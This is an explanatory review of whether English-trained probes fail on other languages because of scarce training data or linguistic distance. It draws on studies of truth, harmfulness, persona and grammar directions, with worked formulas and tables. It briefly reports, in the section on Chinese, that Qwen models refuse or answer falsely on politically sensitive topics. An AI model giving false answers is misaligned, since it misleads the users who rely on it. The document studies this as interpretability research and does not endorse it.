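# Why English-derived probes fail on other languages: scarce training data or linguistic distance

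## What transfer loss is and how the two suspected causes are measured

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property of a text from a language model's internal activations. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, or concern content, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers train most probes on English text. An English-derived probe, one trained only on activations from English text, often works less well on other languages.

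The two main explanations are scarcity and linguistic distance. Under the first, the model saw little text in the other language during training and formed poor representations of it. Under the second, the language differs from English in script, word order or morphology (the way words change form), so a classifier fitted on English does not work on it. Choosing between them requires measuring the transfer loss and each suspected cause, and how each is measured can affect the answer.

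### From activations to a probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward network processes the result, and both add their output to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, has 28 layers, and each of its activations contains 3,072 numbers.

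Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, trained standard probes in 16 languages. One of their datasets holds 1,496 statements about the location of cities ("The city of Lyon is in France"), each labelled true or false. They ran every statement through the model and kept the last token's activation at each layer, because the last token can draw on everything before it. They set aside a fifth of the examples for testing and fitted a logistic regression to the rest. Fitting adjusts the weights w and an offset b to make w·h + b high when the activation h comes from a true statement and low when it comes from a false one. A penalty on large weights makes it harder for the classifier to memorise its training examples.

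The alternative is to take a difference of means. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, averaged the activations of harmful prompts (μ_H) and of harmless prompts (μ_N), subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The vector v is a direction, and a new prompt's score is the dot product h·v. The main direction pools ten languages with plentiful data, including English, so it is not strictly English-derived.

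To test an English-derived probe on another language, a researcher fits it on English activations, freezes its weights and threshold, and uses it to score activations from the same layer of the same model on text in the second language. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) reports this kind of test for all 272 ordered pairs of seventeen languages. The probe separated correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement in XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model. It was trained on at most 300 minimal pairs per language, each made up of two sentences identical except for the agreement error.

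Much of the other evidence comes from related measurements. Li and colleagues trained and tested each probe in the same language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted, separately in each of 31 languages, the direction that separates a model's default assistant behaviour from role-play, and compared the angles between these directions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) searched for subspaces that control a model's grammatical choices in one language and checked whether they also control them in another. The most distantly related measurement is in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which used model activations to predict the brain responses of people listening to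 a story in English, Chinese or French.

### Transfer loss

Let S(a, b) be the score that a probe trained on language a gets on language b. The transfer loss for a target language t is then

Loss(t) = S(en, en) − S(en, t)

The score may be accuracy, the proportion of examples on the right side of the threshold. It may also be AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The choice matters, as a small invented example shows. An English-derived probe for harmfulness flags any prompt that scores above 3. Here are its scores on eight prompts in English and on their translations into a language T:

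| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 2.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Language T | 2, 2.5, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1, 3.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

In T the probe misses two harmful prompts and flags one harmless prompt, so it gets five of eight right and the transfer loss in accuracy is 0.375. But the harmful prompt still outscores the harmless one in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the loss in AUROC is only 0.125. Most of the accuracy loss comes from the threshold, because moving it from 3 to 1.5 would raise accuracy to seven of eight. Aziz and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in real models, where harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along the direction they used but mostly remained separable from harmless ones.

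A transfer loss also needs a comparison with the within-language score S(t, t), the score of a probe trained and tested on t itself. Adding and subtracting that term splits the loss in two:

Loss(t) = [S(en, en) − S(t, t)] + [S(t, t) − S(en, t)]

The first bracket is the loss that a probe trained on the target language would also have. The second is the loss due to fitting on English. If a probe trained on the target language gets 0.875, the accuracy loss of 0.375 divides into 0.125 and 0.25. The split can be much more uneven. In Gemma-7B, Li and colleagues' probes for true statements about cities scored 0.99 when trained and tested in English, and 0.54 when trained and tested in Oriya, a language of eastern India. If an English-derived probe fell to chance on Oriya, nearly all of the loss would fall in the first bracket and so would not be due to fitting on English.

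### Data share and resource tiers

A language's data share is the fraction of a model's pretraining text that is in that language. Most developers do not publish their language mix, so researchers use a proxy, most often the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The proxy has some basis because many training sets are filtered versions of the archive. Common Crawl's list of these includes C4, which Google used for its T5 models, and RefinedWeb, which was used for the Falcon models. Common Crawl estimates the language shares with an automatic detector that can identify 160 languages.

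Both Yoo and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues sort languages into resource tiers by their share of Common Crawl pages. High-resource languages have more than 1% of pages, medium-resource languages have 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages have less than 0.1%. By the November 2024 figures, the thirty non-English languages that Yoo and colleagues examined include eleven high, ten medium and nine low. Tiers make averaging easier but lose information, and studies sometimes classify the same language differently. Hindi is medium-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs, but Li and colleagues counted it as low-resource based on the volume of digital content and linguistic resources. Bengali is medium-resource in Yoo and colleagues' full list but low-resource in the nine-language set of harmful prompts they borrowed for one experiment.

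An older scheme, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), sorts the world's languages into classes from 0 to 5 by how much data is available to researchers. It counts labelled datasets in two large catalogues and uses Wikipedia pages as its measure of unlabelled text. Class 0 contains 2,191 languages with almost no data, or 88% of the total, and class 5 contains seven, including English, Spanish, German, French and Japanese. The classes are coarse and predate most of the models now under study. They also mix the text a model might have trained on with labelled datasets, which have little to do with pretraining.

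Any of these proxies can be badly wrong for a particular model. Yoo and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B, which comes from a Chinese developer, and point out that its training data probably contains a larger share of Chinese than Common Crawl does. Guo and colleagues put the Chinese share for Baichuan2-7B at about 55%, but were unsure enough to repeat their analysis at 40% and 70%. Open data does not fully solve the problem. One model that Boguraev and colleagues studied, mGPT, has a public training corpus, but they still used the number of documents in each language to approximate the amount of text, because rebuilding the training set would have taken too much computation.

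### Typological distance and its substitutes

Typological distance measures how much two languages differ in structure. A researcher computes it by answering the same list of questions about each language (does the verb come last? do nouns have a plural form?) and comparing the answers.

Grambank, the largest grammatical database for this purpose, covers 195 features in 2,467 languages and dialects (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023, *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity*). Guo and colleagues used it to calculate the Hamming distance between languages, which is the proportion of features on which two languages differ. They excluded any feature with no value for one of the pair. The distance is 0.21 between English and French and 0.48 between English and Chinese. If Grambank had values for every feature in all three languages, English would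 differ from French on about 41 features and from Chinese on about 94. For instance, Chinese lacks the inflections that English and French have, and it uses classifiers, which are words placed between a number and a noun.

The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) is older and broader than Grambank, with around 200 features that also cover sounds and vocabulary. But 84% of its values are missing, compared with 24% in Grambank, according to *A study of conceptual language similarity* (2023).

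Studies of language models more often use URIEL, a knowledge base that combines typological data from several sources with information on where languages are spoken and which families they belong to. Its query tool, lang2vec, returns a vector for each language, and a common choice is to take the cosine distance between the vectors a and b:

d = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For vectors of zeros and ones, this distance is 0 when two languages have exactly the same features and 1 when they have none in common. Boguraev and colleagues computed it from the syntax vectors alone, and Rahbar also used URIEL's syntactic distances. URIEL is convenient, but it fills many gaps in its data with estimates from similar languages. *URIEL+* (2024), an extension of the database, found that 31% of the languages for which URIEL returns a distance have no typological data at all, so their distances rest on default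 values. *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) adds that many of the features are redundant, which makes angles between the vectors a weaker guide to structural similarity. The distances are likely to be least reliable for the languages that linguists have described least, many of which also have little text online.

Some studies use "linguistic distance" or "proximity" for a different quantity. Yoo and colleagues controlled for lexical distance, which measures how much words for the same everyday meanings differ in form. They took it from the Automated Similarity Judgment Program (ASJP), a collection of short basic-vocabulary lists. Because this measure excludes grammar, controlling for it leaves open whether word order or morphology matters.

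Language family is another substitute, but a rough one. Hindi and Urdu are Indo-European languages like English, yet both are among the five languages in Rahbar's sample with the greatest average syntactic distance from the others. When Boguraev and colleagues grouped languages by how their grammatical subspaces transferred, the groups matched language families poorly. Script can also be misleading. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same grammar but different scripts, while Turkish and Vietnamese share the Latin alphabet with English but little of its grammar. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026), which studies transfer between training languages rather than probes, found that pairs with a common script transfer more on average. But a model given only whether two languages shared a script predicted the transfer from one particular language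 to another little better than chance.

All of these measures are related. Boguraev and colleagues compared lang2vec distance, Grambank distance, shared vocabulary and token overlap between languages, and found a positive correlation between every pair. Finding an effect with one measure therefore does not show which kind of distance is responsible.

### Tokenizer fertility

Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens a model's tokenizer produces per word. Guo and colleagues report 1.4 tokens per word in English and 2.4 in Chinese for the tokenizer of XLM-R, a multilingual model. Words are hard to count in languages that do not put spaces between them. Yoo and colleagues included four such languages (Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese), so they counted tokens per character, then checked the result against tokens per word in the languages that use spaces.

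Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, can reflect both scarce training data and linguistic distance. Developers usually train the tokenizer on text much like the model's own training data, so it splits words into smaller pieces in languages that are rare in that data. Script and morphology also affect how well a language fits a shared vocabulary. Measuring how often long token sequences occur does not show whether they damage a probe.

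### Why a raw correlation is ambiguous

Many of the languages that are rare in training data are also far from English. Seven of the eleven high-resource languages in Yoo and colleagues' list are European relatives of English, such as German and Spanish. None of the nine low-resource languages is European, and seven of them, including Tamil and Burmese, use a non-Latin script. The same pattern holds on a larger scale. Joshi and colleagues counted 1,139 possible values of the WALS features, such as a particular order of subject, object and verb. Of these, 549 occur in the poorly resourced classes 0 to 2 but in none of the languages of classes 3 to 5. Transfer loss would therefore fall with data share and rise with distance from English even if only one of the two mattered. Statistical controls can only partly remove this confounding.

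Some languages do not fit this pattern. Japanese is in Joshi and colleagues' top class, has more than 1% of Common Crawl pages, and accounts for 5.1% of websites in an April 2025 count by W3Techs (2026), a firm that surveys web technology. But it differs from English in that it puts the verb last, marks grammatical roles with particles after the noun and has its own writing system. Joshi and colleagues place Afrikaans in class 3, two classes below Japanese, but like English it is a Germanic language with very little inflection, written in the Latin alphabet. An English-derived probe should lose more on Afrikaans than on Japanese if scarcity is the main cause, and more on Japanese if distance is.

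Afrikaans is an imperfect test, though, because it descends from Dutch, which has far more text online. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, cites controlled studies in which adding related languages to the training data improved performance on low-resource ones. A small transfer loss on Afrikaans might therefore be due as much to Dutch training text as to any similarity to English.

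## The case that scarce training data is the main cause

A multilingual model trained mostly on English text appears to form its directions for concepts such as truth or harmfulness mainly from English examples. To use them in another language, its early layers appear to convert that language's words into the representations that the English equivalents produce. The model can learn this conversion only from text that contains the language. On this account, a model trained on plenty of French produces similar middle-layer activations for a French sentence and its English translation, so an English-derived probe works on both. If the same model has seen very little Swahili, its activations for a Swahili sentence hold less of the meaning, or hold it along other directions, and the probe fails.

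If scarce training data is the main cause, grammar and script matter little in themselves. A model's representations of a language quite unlike English should align with its representations of English once it has been trained on enough text in that language.

### How a shared space forms

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, looked for this conversion in EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model whose training data has a known share of each language. They changed the model's activations rather than probing them. While the model translated one word, such as "skirt" from Estonian to French, they overwrote the activation at that word with an average of activations from translations of "mill" between other languages. If the model then wrote the French word for "mill", the average must have held the concept in a form the model could use to write French. They repeated this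 for 256 pairs of concepts at 26 points during training.

The swap worked from early in training, so the shared space forms early, but languages varied in how well they connected to it. English output gained most from the swap, followed by Chinese and then Russian, the same order as their shares of the training text (English at least 32.5%, Chinese 3–4%, Russian 2–3%). Three output languages are too few to establish a trend, but ordinary word translation also depended on a language's share of the training text, and that test covered more languages. The model mostly failed on Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its training data.

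Cantonese was also missing from the training data, yet the model translated it fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin. Similarity to a well-resourced language can therefore make up for missing data, and Körner and colleagues conclude that both similarity and the amount of data matter. Scarcity could still be the main cause if the relevant quantity is text in the language or its close relatives, but "scarce" is then harder to define without a measure of linguistic distance.

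In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) could vary the amount of data directly by using Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. They gave pairs of models translations of the same sentences, each in the model's own language, and measured how similar a pattern the sentences formed in both, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity rose with every increase in training data. Some of that rise may come from model size, because the models trained on the two larger datasets were also larger.

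Their results for Swahili are particularly relevant because Swahili comes last in several comparisons of multilingual models. The Swahili and English models had each trained on 1,000 megabytes. Correctly paired sentences scored 0.59 higher than randomly paired ones at the middle layer, compared with last-layer margins of 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. With equal data, Swahili grammar is evidently no great obstacle to forming representations like those of English. But distance still had an effect. Among 36 pairs of better-resourced languages with equal data, syntactic distance was the strongest predictor of similarity (ρ = −0.64). The measure also ignores rotation, so two models can score highly even if a concept points in different directions in each, in which case an English-derived probe would fail.

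A map between two models shows what happens when its training data contains little of a language. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear map with an offset between the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using OpenWebText, a mostly English collection of web pages. They used the map to transfer steering vectors between the models. Steering vectors are directions along which researchers adjust a model's activations to change its output. Each vector made the model answer English prompts in another European language.

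A German vector from the larger model made the smaller one answer in German 79% of the time, almost as often as the smaller model's own German vector (81%). For Hungarian the figures were 6% and 72%, and for Latvian 0% and 50%. The smaller model had usable directions for Hungarian and Latvian, but the map between the models missed them. Across 20 languages, transfer improved with the logarithm of a language's frequency in OpenWebText, although Chen and colleagues plot this relationship without giving a coefficient. Their plot uses the ratio of transferred to original performance, which is unstable where the original vector barely works, as happened for several languages in the larger model. The experiment also transferred vectors between models rather than from English to another language, so it is an analogy for the proposed mechanism, in which a map fitted to little text in a language can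 miss a direction that exists.

### Assistant directions in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for the scarcity explanation within a single multilingual model. They studied a direction between default behaviour and role-play, which they call the "Assistant Axis", mainly in Qwen3-32B.

They took 30 roles, such as journalist, shaman and prisoner, and 50 questions, such as how to achieve world peace. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the roles and questions into 30 languages. In each language, the model answered every question once in its default state and once in each role, and a second model judged whether it had stayed in character. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers judged to be in character. The axis is the mean default activation minus the mean of these role averages.

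Two separate extractions in English gave directions with a cosine of 0.969, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Cosines between English and the other 30 languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. High-resource languages averaged 0.846, medium-resource ones 0.777 and low-resource ones 0.577. This order held at every layer, although the gap narrowed in later layers.

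The cosine rose with a language's share of Common Crawl pages, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.774. So did the length of the axis, which measures how far apart the default and role-playing states are. The relationship held in two other models, but with very different strength:

| Model | ρ between data share and cosine with English | ρ between data share and length of axis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.774 | 0.904 |
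| Gemma 2 27B | 0.834 | 0.835 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.482 | 0.529 |

Data share accounts for about 60% of the variation in the ranking of languages in Qwen, 70% in Gemma and 23% in Llama (the squares of the values in the first column). Either most of the differences between languages in Llama have another source, or Common Crawl is a poor guide to Llama's training text.

### Noise, vocabulary and tokenization

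Low-resource directions might differ from the English one just because they are noisier. Yoo and colleagues therefore extracted the Swahili direction twice, and the two versions had a cosine of 0.886. If the noise in each extraction is independent, it lowers the measured cosine between Swahili and English to about √(0.886 × 0.969), or 0.93, of its true value. Correcting for this raises the cosine only from 0.378 to about 0.41. But a repeat run cannot detect an error common to both runs, such as consistently poor translation, and no native speakers checked the translations.

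The judge created another imbalance by accepting 82% of role-playing answers in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones, which left fewer low-resource answers to average. When Yoo and colleagues included the answers the judge had rejected, the correlation between share and cosine was still 0.774. A different method of extracting the persona also kept the three tiers in the same order.

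Lexical distance from English correlated with the cosine when taken alone, but it was not significant in a regression that also included data share (p = 0.176). In that regression, share had a coefficient of β = 0.697 (p < 0.001), meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in share went with a rise of about 0.7 standard deviations in cosine.

This is weaker evidence against distance than it may seem, because lexical distance leaves out grammar. It also separates German from Tamil much better than it separates Tamil from Vietnamese, since Tamil and Vietnamese both share little basic vocabulary with English. A regression using syntactic distance could give a different result. With 30 languages, a p-value of 0.176 is also compatible with a modest effect.

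Tokenizer fertility was a stronger rival explanation. On its own, it correlated more strongly with the cosine than data share did (ρ = −0.875 versus 0.774). When the regression included both, their coefficients were similar in size, at 0.485 for share (p = 0.002) and −0.429 for fertility (p = 0.005). In the regression for axis length, which also included both, share had a coefficient of 0.758 and fertility had no significant effect (p = 0.544). If scarce data causes high fertility, 0.485 understates the effect of scarcity because it excludes the part that occurs through the tokenizer. If script and morphology cause high fertility, some of fertility's effect is due to linguistic distance.

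### The Chinese exception

Of the languages in the sample, Chinese has one of the largest shares of Common Crawl, and probably an even larger share of Qwen's training text. Yet its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language. Its average cosine with all 29 other languages was also low, at 0.509, compared with an average of 0.785 among those 29.

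Lack of data cannot explain this. Grammatical distance alone cannot easily explain it either, because Japanese is also very unlike English but came out closer to it. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant has a different character. Qwen models refuse or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese, and training them to do so might add a rule-following component to the persona. The Chinese axis was also the longest of the 31 (28.25, against 23.17 for English), which fits this account. Plentiful data seems to have given the model a distinct Chinese assistant rather than a copy of the English one.

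The exception suggests that the mechanism is incomplete. A model also learns from text in a language what assistants are like in that language, and developers may give languages different amounts and kinds of conversational training. Data share could be a proxy for either. Yoo and colleagues had no access to Qwen's training data and say that their correlations do not establish a cause. A model trained mostly on Chinese, such as the one Guo and colleagues used, offers a more direct test.

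### From directions to probe scores

A low cosine does not translate directly into a low probe score. Suppose that the two classes in a language lie d standard deviations apart along that language's own direction, with equal spread in every direction. If the English direction has cosine c with it, the English-derived probe's AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(c·d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the Swahili cosine of 0.378. If d is 6, a probe along the language's own direction scores almost 1.00 and the English-derived one 0.95. If d is 3, they score 0.98 and 0.79. The same angle can thus cost a probe very little or a great deal, depending on how well the language separates the classes to begin with. That makes the shorter axes in low-resource languages as important as their angles.

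Li and colleagues had already found in 2024 that probes score lower in low-resource languages, in work published at a workshop in 2025. Besides English, they tested six languages that they counted as high-resource (German, French, Chinese, Spanish, Russian and Indonesian) and nine as low-resource (Oriya, Hindi, Burmese, Hawaiian, Kannada, Tamil, Telugu, Kazakh and Turkmen). Averaging their scores for true and false statements about cities gives:

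| Model | English | Six other high-resource languages | Nine low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Each probe was trained and tested in the same language, so these gaps cannot come from fitting the probes on English. They suggest that the models represent the facts less clearly in low-resource languages, or that the machine translations into those languages were worse.

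Li and colleagues also compared the probes' weight vectors. In Qwen-1.8B, on a second dataset of hotel reviews, the German and French vectors had similarities above 0.6 with English at most layers. Those for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya usually stayed below 0.3, and the vectors for low-resource languages also differed from one another. Tamil and Telugu are related and have similar grammar, so if linguistic structure alone explained the differences, their vectors should be similar. However, the low similarities may be due to noise, because a probe that has learned almost nothing has nearly arbitrary weights, and Li and colleagues did not report a repeat extraction like the one for Swahili.

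Some of the individual scores don't fit the scarcity explanation well. In Qwen-7B, the probe scored 0.65 in Hawaiian and 0.50 in Hindi, although Hindi has far more text online. The three low-resource languages in Latin or Cyrillic script scored between 0.65 and 0.67, while the six in Indian or Burmese scripts scored between 0.39 and 0.50. Familiar spellings of city names may have helped the first group. In Gemma-7B, Hawaiian (0.74) and Hindi (0.76) scored about the same, but so did Chinese (0.76), despite its much larger share of the data.

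In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) found that when probes do transfer from English, their performance fell most in low-resource languages when harmless test prompts resembled harmful ones.

### Models with known training data

A few studies don't need Common Crawl as a proxy because they use models whose training data has a known amount of text in each language. *Language Ranker* (2024) used the published language shares for Llama 2 and compared the model's representations of other languages with those of English. German, at 0.17% of the training text, had a similarity to English of 0.723. Kannada and Urdu, each below 0.01%, had similarities of 0.236 and 0.275. The German result suggests that a small share of a very large training set can be enough for high similarity, but German is also one of the closest relatives of English in the comparison.

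Two studies of task performance compared the effects of text quantity and syntactic similarity, a control that Yoo and colleagues lacked. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) examined nominally English models whose training data contained some text in other languages. The amount of text in a language generally correlated with performance more strongly than syntactic distance from English did, especially in RoBERTa. The relationship was weaker in BERT and T5, probably because of how their tokenizers handled other scripts.

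*Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) found a similar result for tasks that test whether a model recognises different senses of a word. Pretraining size correlated better and more consistently with accuracy after transfer, except in BLOOM, a model with an unusual language mix. A language's share of Common Crawl can also predict performance well. In *M-GATE* (2026), the logarithm of that share had a correlation of 0.86 with translation quality across 29 languages. Maltese did much better than its tiny share would suggest, perhaps because the European Union publishes many translated documents in it.

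None of these tasks tests a probe, and good translation does not guarantee that a concept lies along the same direction as in English. The word-sense study also found that syntactic similarity was highly correlated with pretraining size. The study presents this as a further reason to doubt that similarity matters, but the correlation is an equally strong reason to doubt the apparent effect of data.

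## The case that linguistic distance is the main cause

A probe trained on English text learns whatever separates its two classes in that text, and some of that may be specific to English. English marks a plural subject on both the noun and the verb ("the man is", "the men are"), whereas Chinese verbs never agree with their subjects. Arabic has a dual form for exactly two things, which Boguraev and colleagues point out might disrupt a number feature learned from English. Languages can also mark the same distinction in different places. Russian past-tense verbs show the gender of their subject, so a sentence about Maria has a feminine verb, while in the English translation only her name indicates her gender until a pronoun appears.

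On this account, an English-derived direction combines a component shared with other languages and a component tied to English endings, function words and word order. The English component does not help in a language that works differently, however much text in that language the model trained on. Suppose the two classes in English lie two standard deviations apart along a shared axis and two apart along an English-only axis. In the other language, they are equally far apart along the shared axis and along an axis specific to that language. A probe trained and tested within either language has an AUROC of 0.98. The two languages' directions have a cosine of only 0.5, so the English-derived probe scores 0.84 on the other language. Scarcity causes none of this loss, because the model represents both languages equally well in this example.

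Distance therefore predicts high within-language scores together with a large transfer loss, even for languages with plenty of training text.

### English-derived probes for grammaticality

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 50,000 English sentences and copies corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested the probes on sentences in six other languages, labelled acceptable or unacceptable. In Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 0.83 for Swedish, 0.73 for Dutch, 0.70 for Italian and Japanese, 0.67 for Chinese and 0.65 for Russian.

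The two Germanic languages score highest, and Swedish scores well above Russian even though Russian has far more text online. But Japanese does as well as Italian and better than Russian, which distance from English would not predict. Each language also has its own benchmark, and the Swedish one creates unacceptable sentences by deleting words or swapping adjacent ones, much like the probe's training data, so the high Swedish score may have little to do with the language. Rahbar found a clearer trend for agreement probes, whose accuracy fell as syntactic distance increased (r = −0.66).

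*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested how much grammaticality probes depend on particular English cues by fitting probes on one of 40 sets of English grammatical errors and applying them to the others. Most of the successful probes also worked on unfamiliar kinds of error, but accuracy was higher on the kind used in training, by an average of 14% at the word where the error appears and 7% at the end of the sentence. Grammaticality probes thus seem to have a large general component and a smaller specific one. The paper also applied probes across languages, and accuracy fell slightly in Llama models but severely in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. The distance between two languages is the same for every model, so something about the models or their training must also matter.

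### Swapping a grammatical feature between sentences

The most detailed evidence for distance comes from interventions rather than probes. Boguraev and colleagues studied fifteen languages in four models: mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama 3.2. They used three constructions:

| Construction | English example | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man/men near the cabinet is/are | 12, all Indo-European |
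| Pronoun gender | James/Mary lied because he/she | 13, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean |
| Missing object | I know that/what she saw the/. | 7, all Indo-European |

In the third construction, "I know that she saw" needs an object, whereas "I know what she saw" can end there.

Their method, Distributed Alignment Search, looks for a line in activation space that controls the model's choice. It starts with two sentences that differ in one feature. The base sentence might begin "The man near the cabinet", which the model should continue with "is", and the source sentence "The men near the cabinet", which calls for "are". The method records the activations b and s at the same layer and position in both sentences, then replaces b with

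b* = b + [(s − b)·a] a

where a is a vector of length one. This gives the base activation the source's value along a and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged. If the source has a value of 2 along a and the base has −1, the swap adds 3a. The model then runs on from the altered activation. Gradient descent adjusts a until the swap makes the model favour "are", and the procedure repeats this at every layer and position.

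To test transfer, Boguraev and colleagues kept the English vector fixed and performed the same swap between Italian sentences, "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola". If the model shifted from "è" to "sono", the English vector also controlled grammatical number in Italian. They tested each vector on 100 new sentence pairs per language. Their score, the odds, rises as the swap makes the source word (here "sono") more likely and the base word ("è") less likely. For each position, they took the highest score at any layer, the "max odds".

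Unlike a probe test, this method measures whether a direction affects the model's output, rather than whether a classifier can read the feature. It also uses only the difference between two sentences in the same language. If every Italian activation were shifted by the same amount, the shift would cancel out in s − b, although it could make a probe's threshold wrong.

The swaps transferred much better than two controls. One control used the same sentences but unrelated target words, such as "dog" and "give". The other applied a vector learned for a different construction. Transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts, so the models use some of the same grammatical mechanisms for all these languages. The dispute is over why some pairs of languages share more of these mechanisms than others.

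### The effect of typological distance

To explain these differences, Boguraev and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that includes separate adjustments for groups in the data. They fitted one for each of the nine sentence positions:

max odds = β₀ + β₁·distance + β₂·size + β₃·(distance × size) + u(source language) + v(target language) + w(model) + error

Distance is the lang2vec syntactic distance between the two languages, and size is the model's number of parameters. The source language is the one in which they found the vector, and the target language is the one in which they tested it. Because they standardised distance, β₁ gives the change in max odds for a rise of one standard deviation in distance, in a model of average size:

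| Construction | Position of the swap | Distance (β₁) | Distance × size (β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | First noun ("the man/men") | −0.577 | −0.043 |
| | Preposition ("near") | −0.558 | −0.100* |
| | Second noun ("the cabinet") | −0.432 | −0.078* |
| Pronoun gender | Name ("James/Mary") | −0.462 | −0.055 |
| | Verb ("lied") | −0.320 | −0.158* |
| | "Because" | −0.498 | −0.063 |
| Missing object | "That/what" | −0.544 | 0.015 |
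| | Subject ("she") | −0.781 | 0.010 |
| | Verb ("saw") | −1.04 | −0.103 |

All nine distance coefficients are significant at p < 0.001, and asterisks mark the interactions with p < 0.01. The direction of the effect is therefore consistent, but its size is harder to compare across constructions because swaps in the missing-object sentences started with much higher odds within a language and so had further to fall. Boguraev and colleagues do not say whether the regression excludes cases where the source and target languages are the same. Including them would steepen the slopes, since they have zero distance and the highest scores.

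Distance mattered more in larger models at three of the six agreement positions. At the verb in the gender sentences, the slope for distance is about −0.16 for a model one standard deviation smaller than average and −0.48 for a model one standard deviation larger. If distance mattered only because small models had learned distant languages badly, its effect should shrink as models get larger. However, the comparison covers only four models, with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, and it does not isolate size because the largest, Tiny Aya, also differs from the others in its training data.

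### What the language adjustments absorb

Neither the main regression nor its appendix includes a term for data share. Only u and v, the adjustments for source and target language, control for it. Suppose Romanian receives weak transfer from every other language because the models trained on little Romanian. Then v lowers the prediction for every pair with Romanian as the target, and distance does not have to explain the weak transfer. The adjustments can absorb the average effect of anything specific to one language, including its data share, its tokenization or a poorly written set of test sentences.

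The adjustments for individual languages cannot account for an effect specific to a pair of languages. Two well-resourced languages might share more than their separate adjustments imply, for instance because the web contains many translations between them. Each language also has a single pair of adjustments for all four models, even though the models trained on different mixtures of text. The method also pulls the adjustments towards zero and assumes they are unrelated to distance. If the rarer languages are also the more distant ones, the distance coefficient can include some of the effect of scarcity.

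The adjustments can separate the effect of distance from the effect of data because each language is paired with many others at different distances. If every probe were derived from English, each target language would have only one distance, and adjusting for that language would remove the effect of its distance along with the effect of its data. The coefficients therefore describe distance between languages in general, with English as only one of the sources.

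Boguraev and colleagues did examine training data separately, but only in mGPT. They gave each language a "hub score" for how strongly it sent and received transfer. They then compared this score with the language's typological centrality, meaning how close it is on average to the others in the sample, and with its number of documents in the training corpus:

| Correlation with hub score | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Missing object |
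|---|---|---|---|
| Typological centrality | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Training documents | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Centrality has the stronger correlation in every column, but each correlation is based on only seven to thirteen languages. For pronoun gender, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.56 to 0.95 for centrality and 0.28 to 0.91 for documents, so the data do not clearly show which correlation is stronger. Pronoun gender is also the only construction that includes non-Indo-European languages.

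Most of the fifteen languages have plenty of training text, and the models chose the right word at least 90% of the time in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction. It is therefore hard to attribute the effect of distance to severe scarcity. But a sample with so few low-resource languages was also unlikely to reveal a strong effect of the amount of training data. The results show that distance matters among languages the models handle well, but not how it compares with scarcity for a language like Oriya or Swahili.

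### Shared script

Some of the evidence for linguistic distance concerns script rather than grammar. It comes from studies of how well a trained task or added training text carries over to another language, not from studies of probe transfer.

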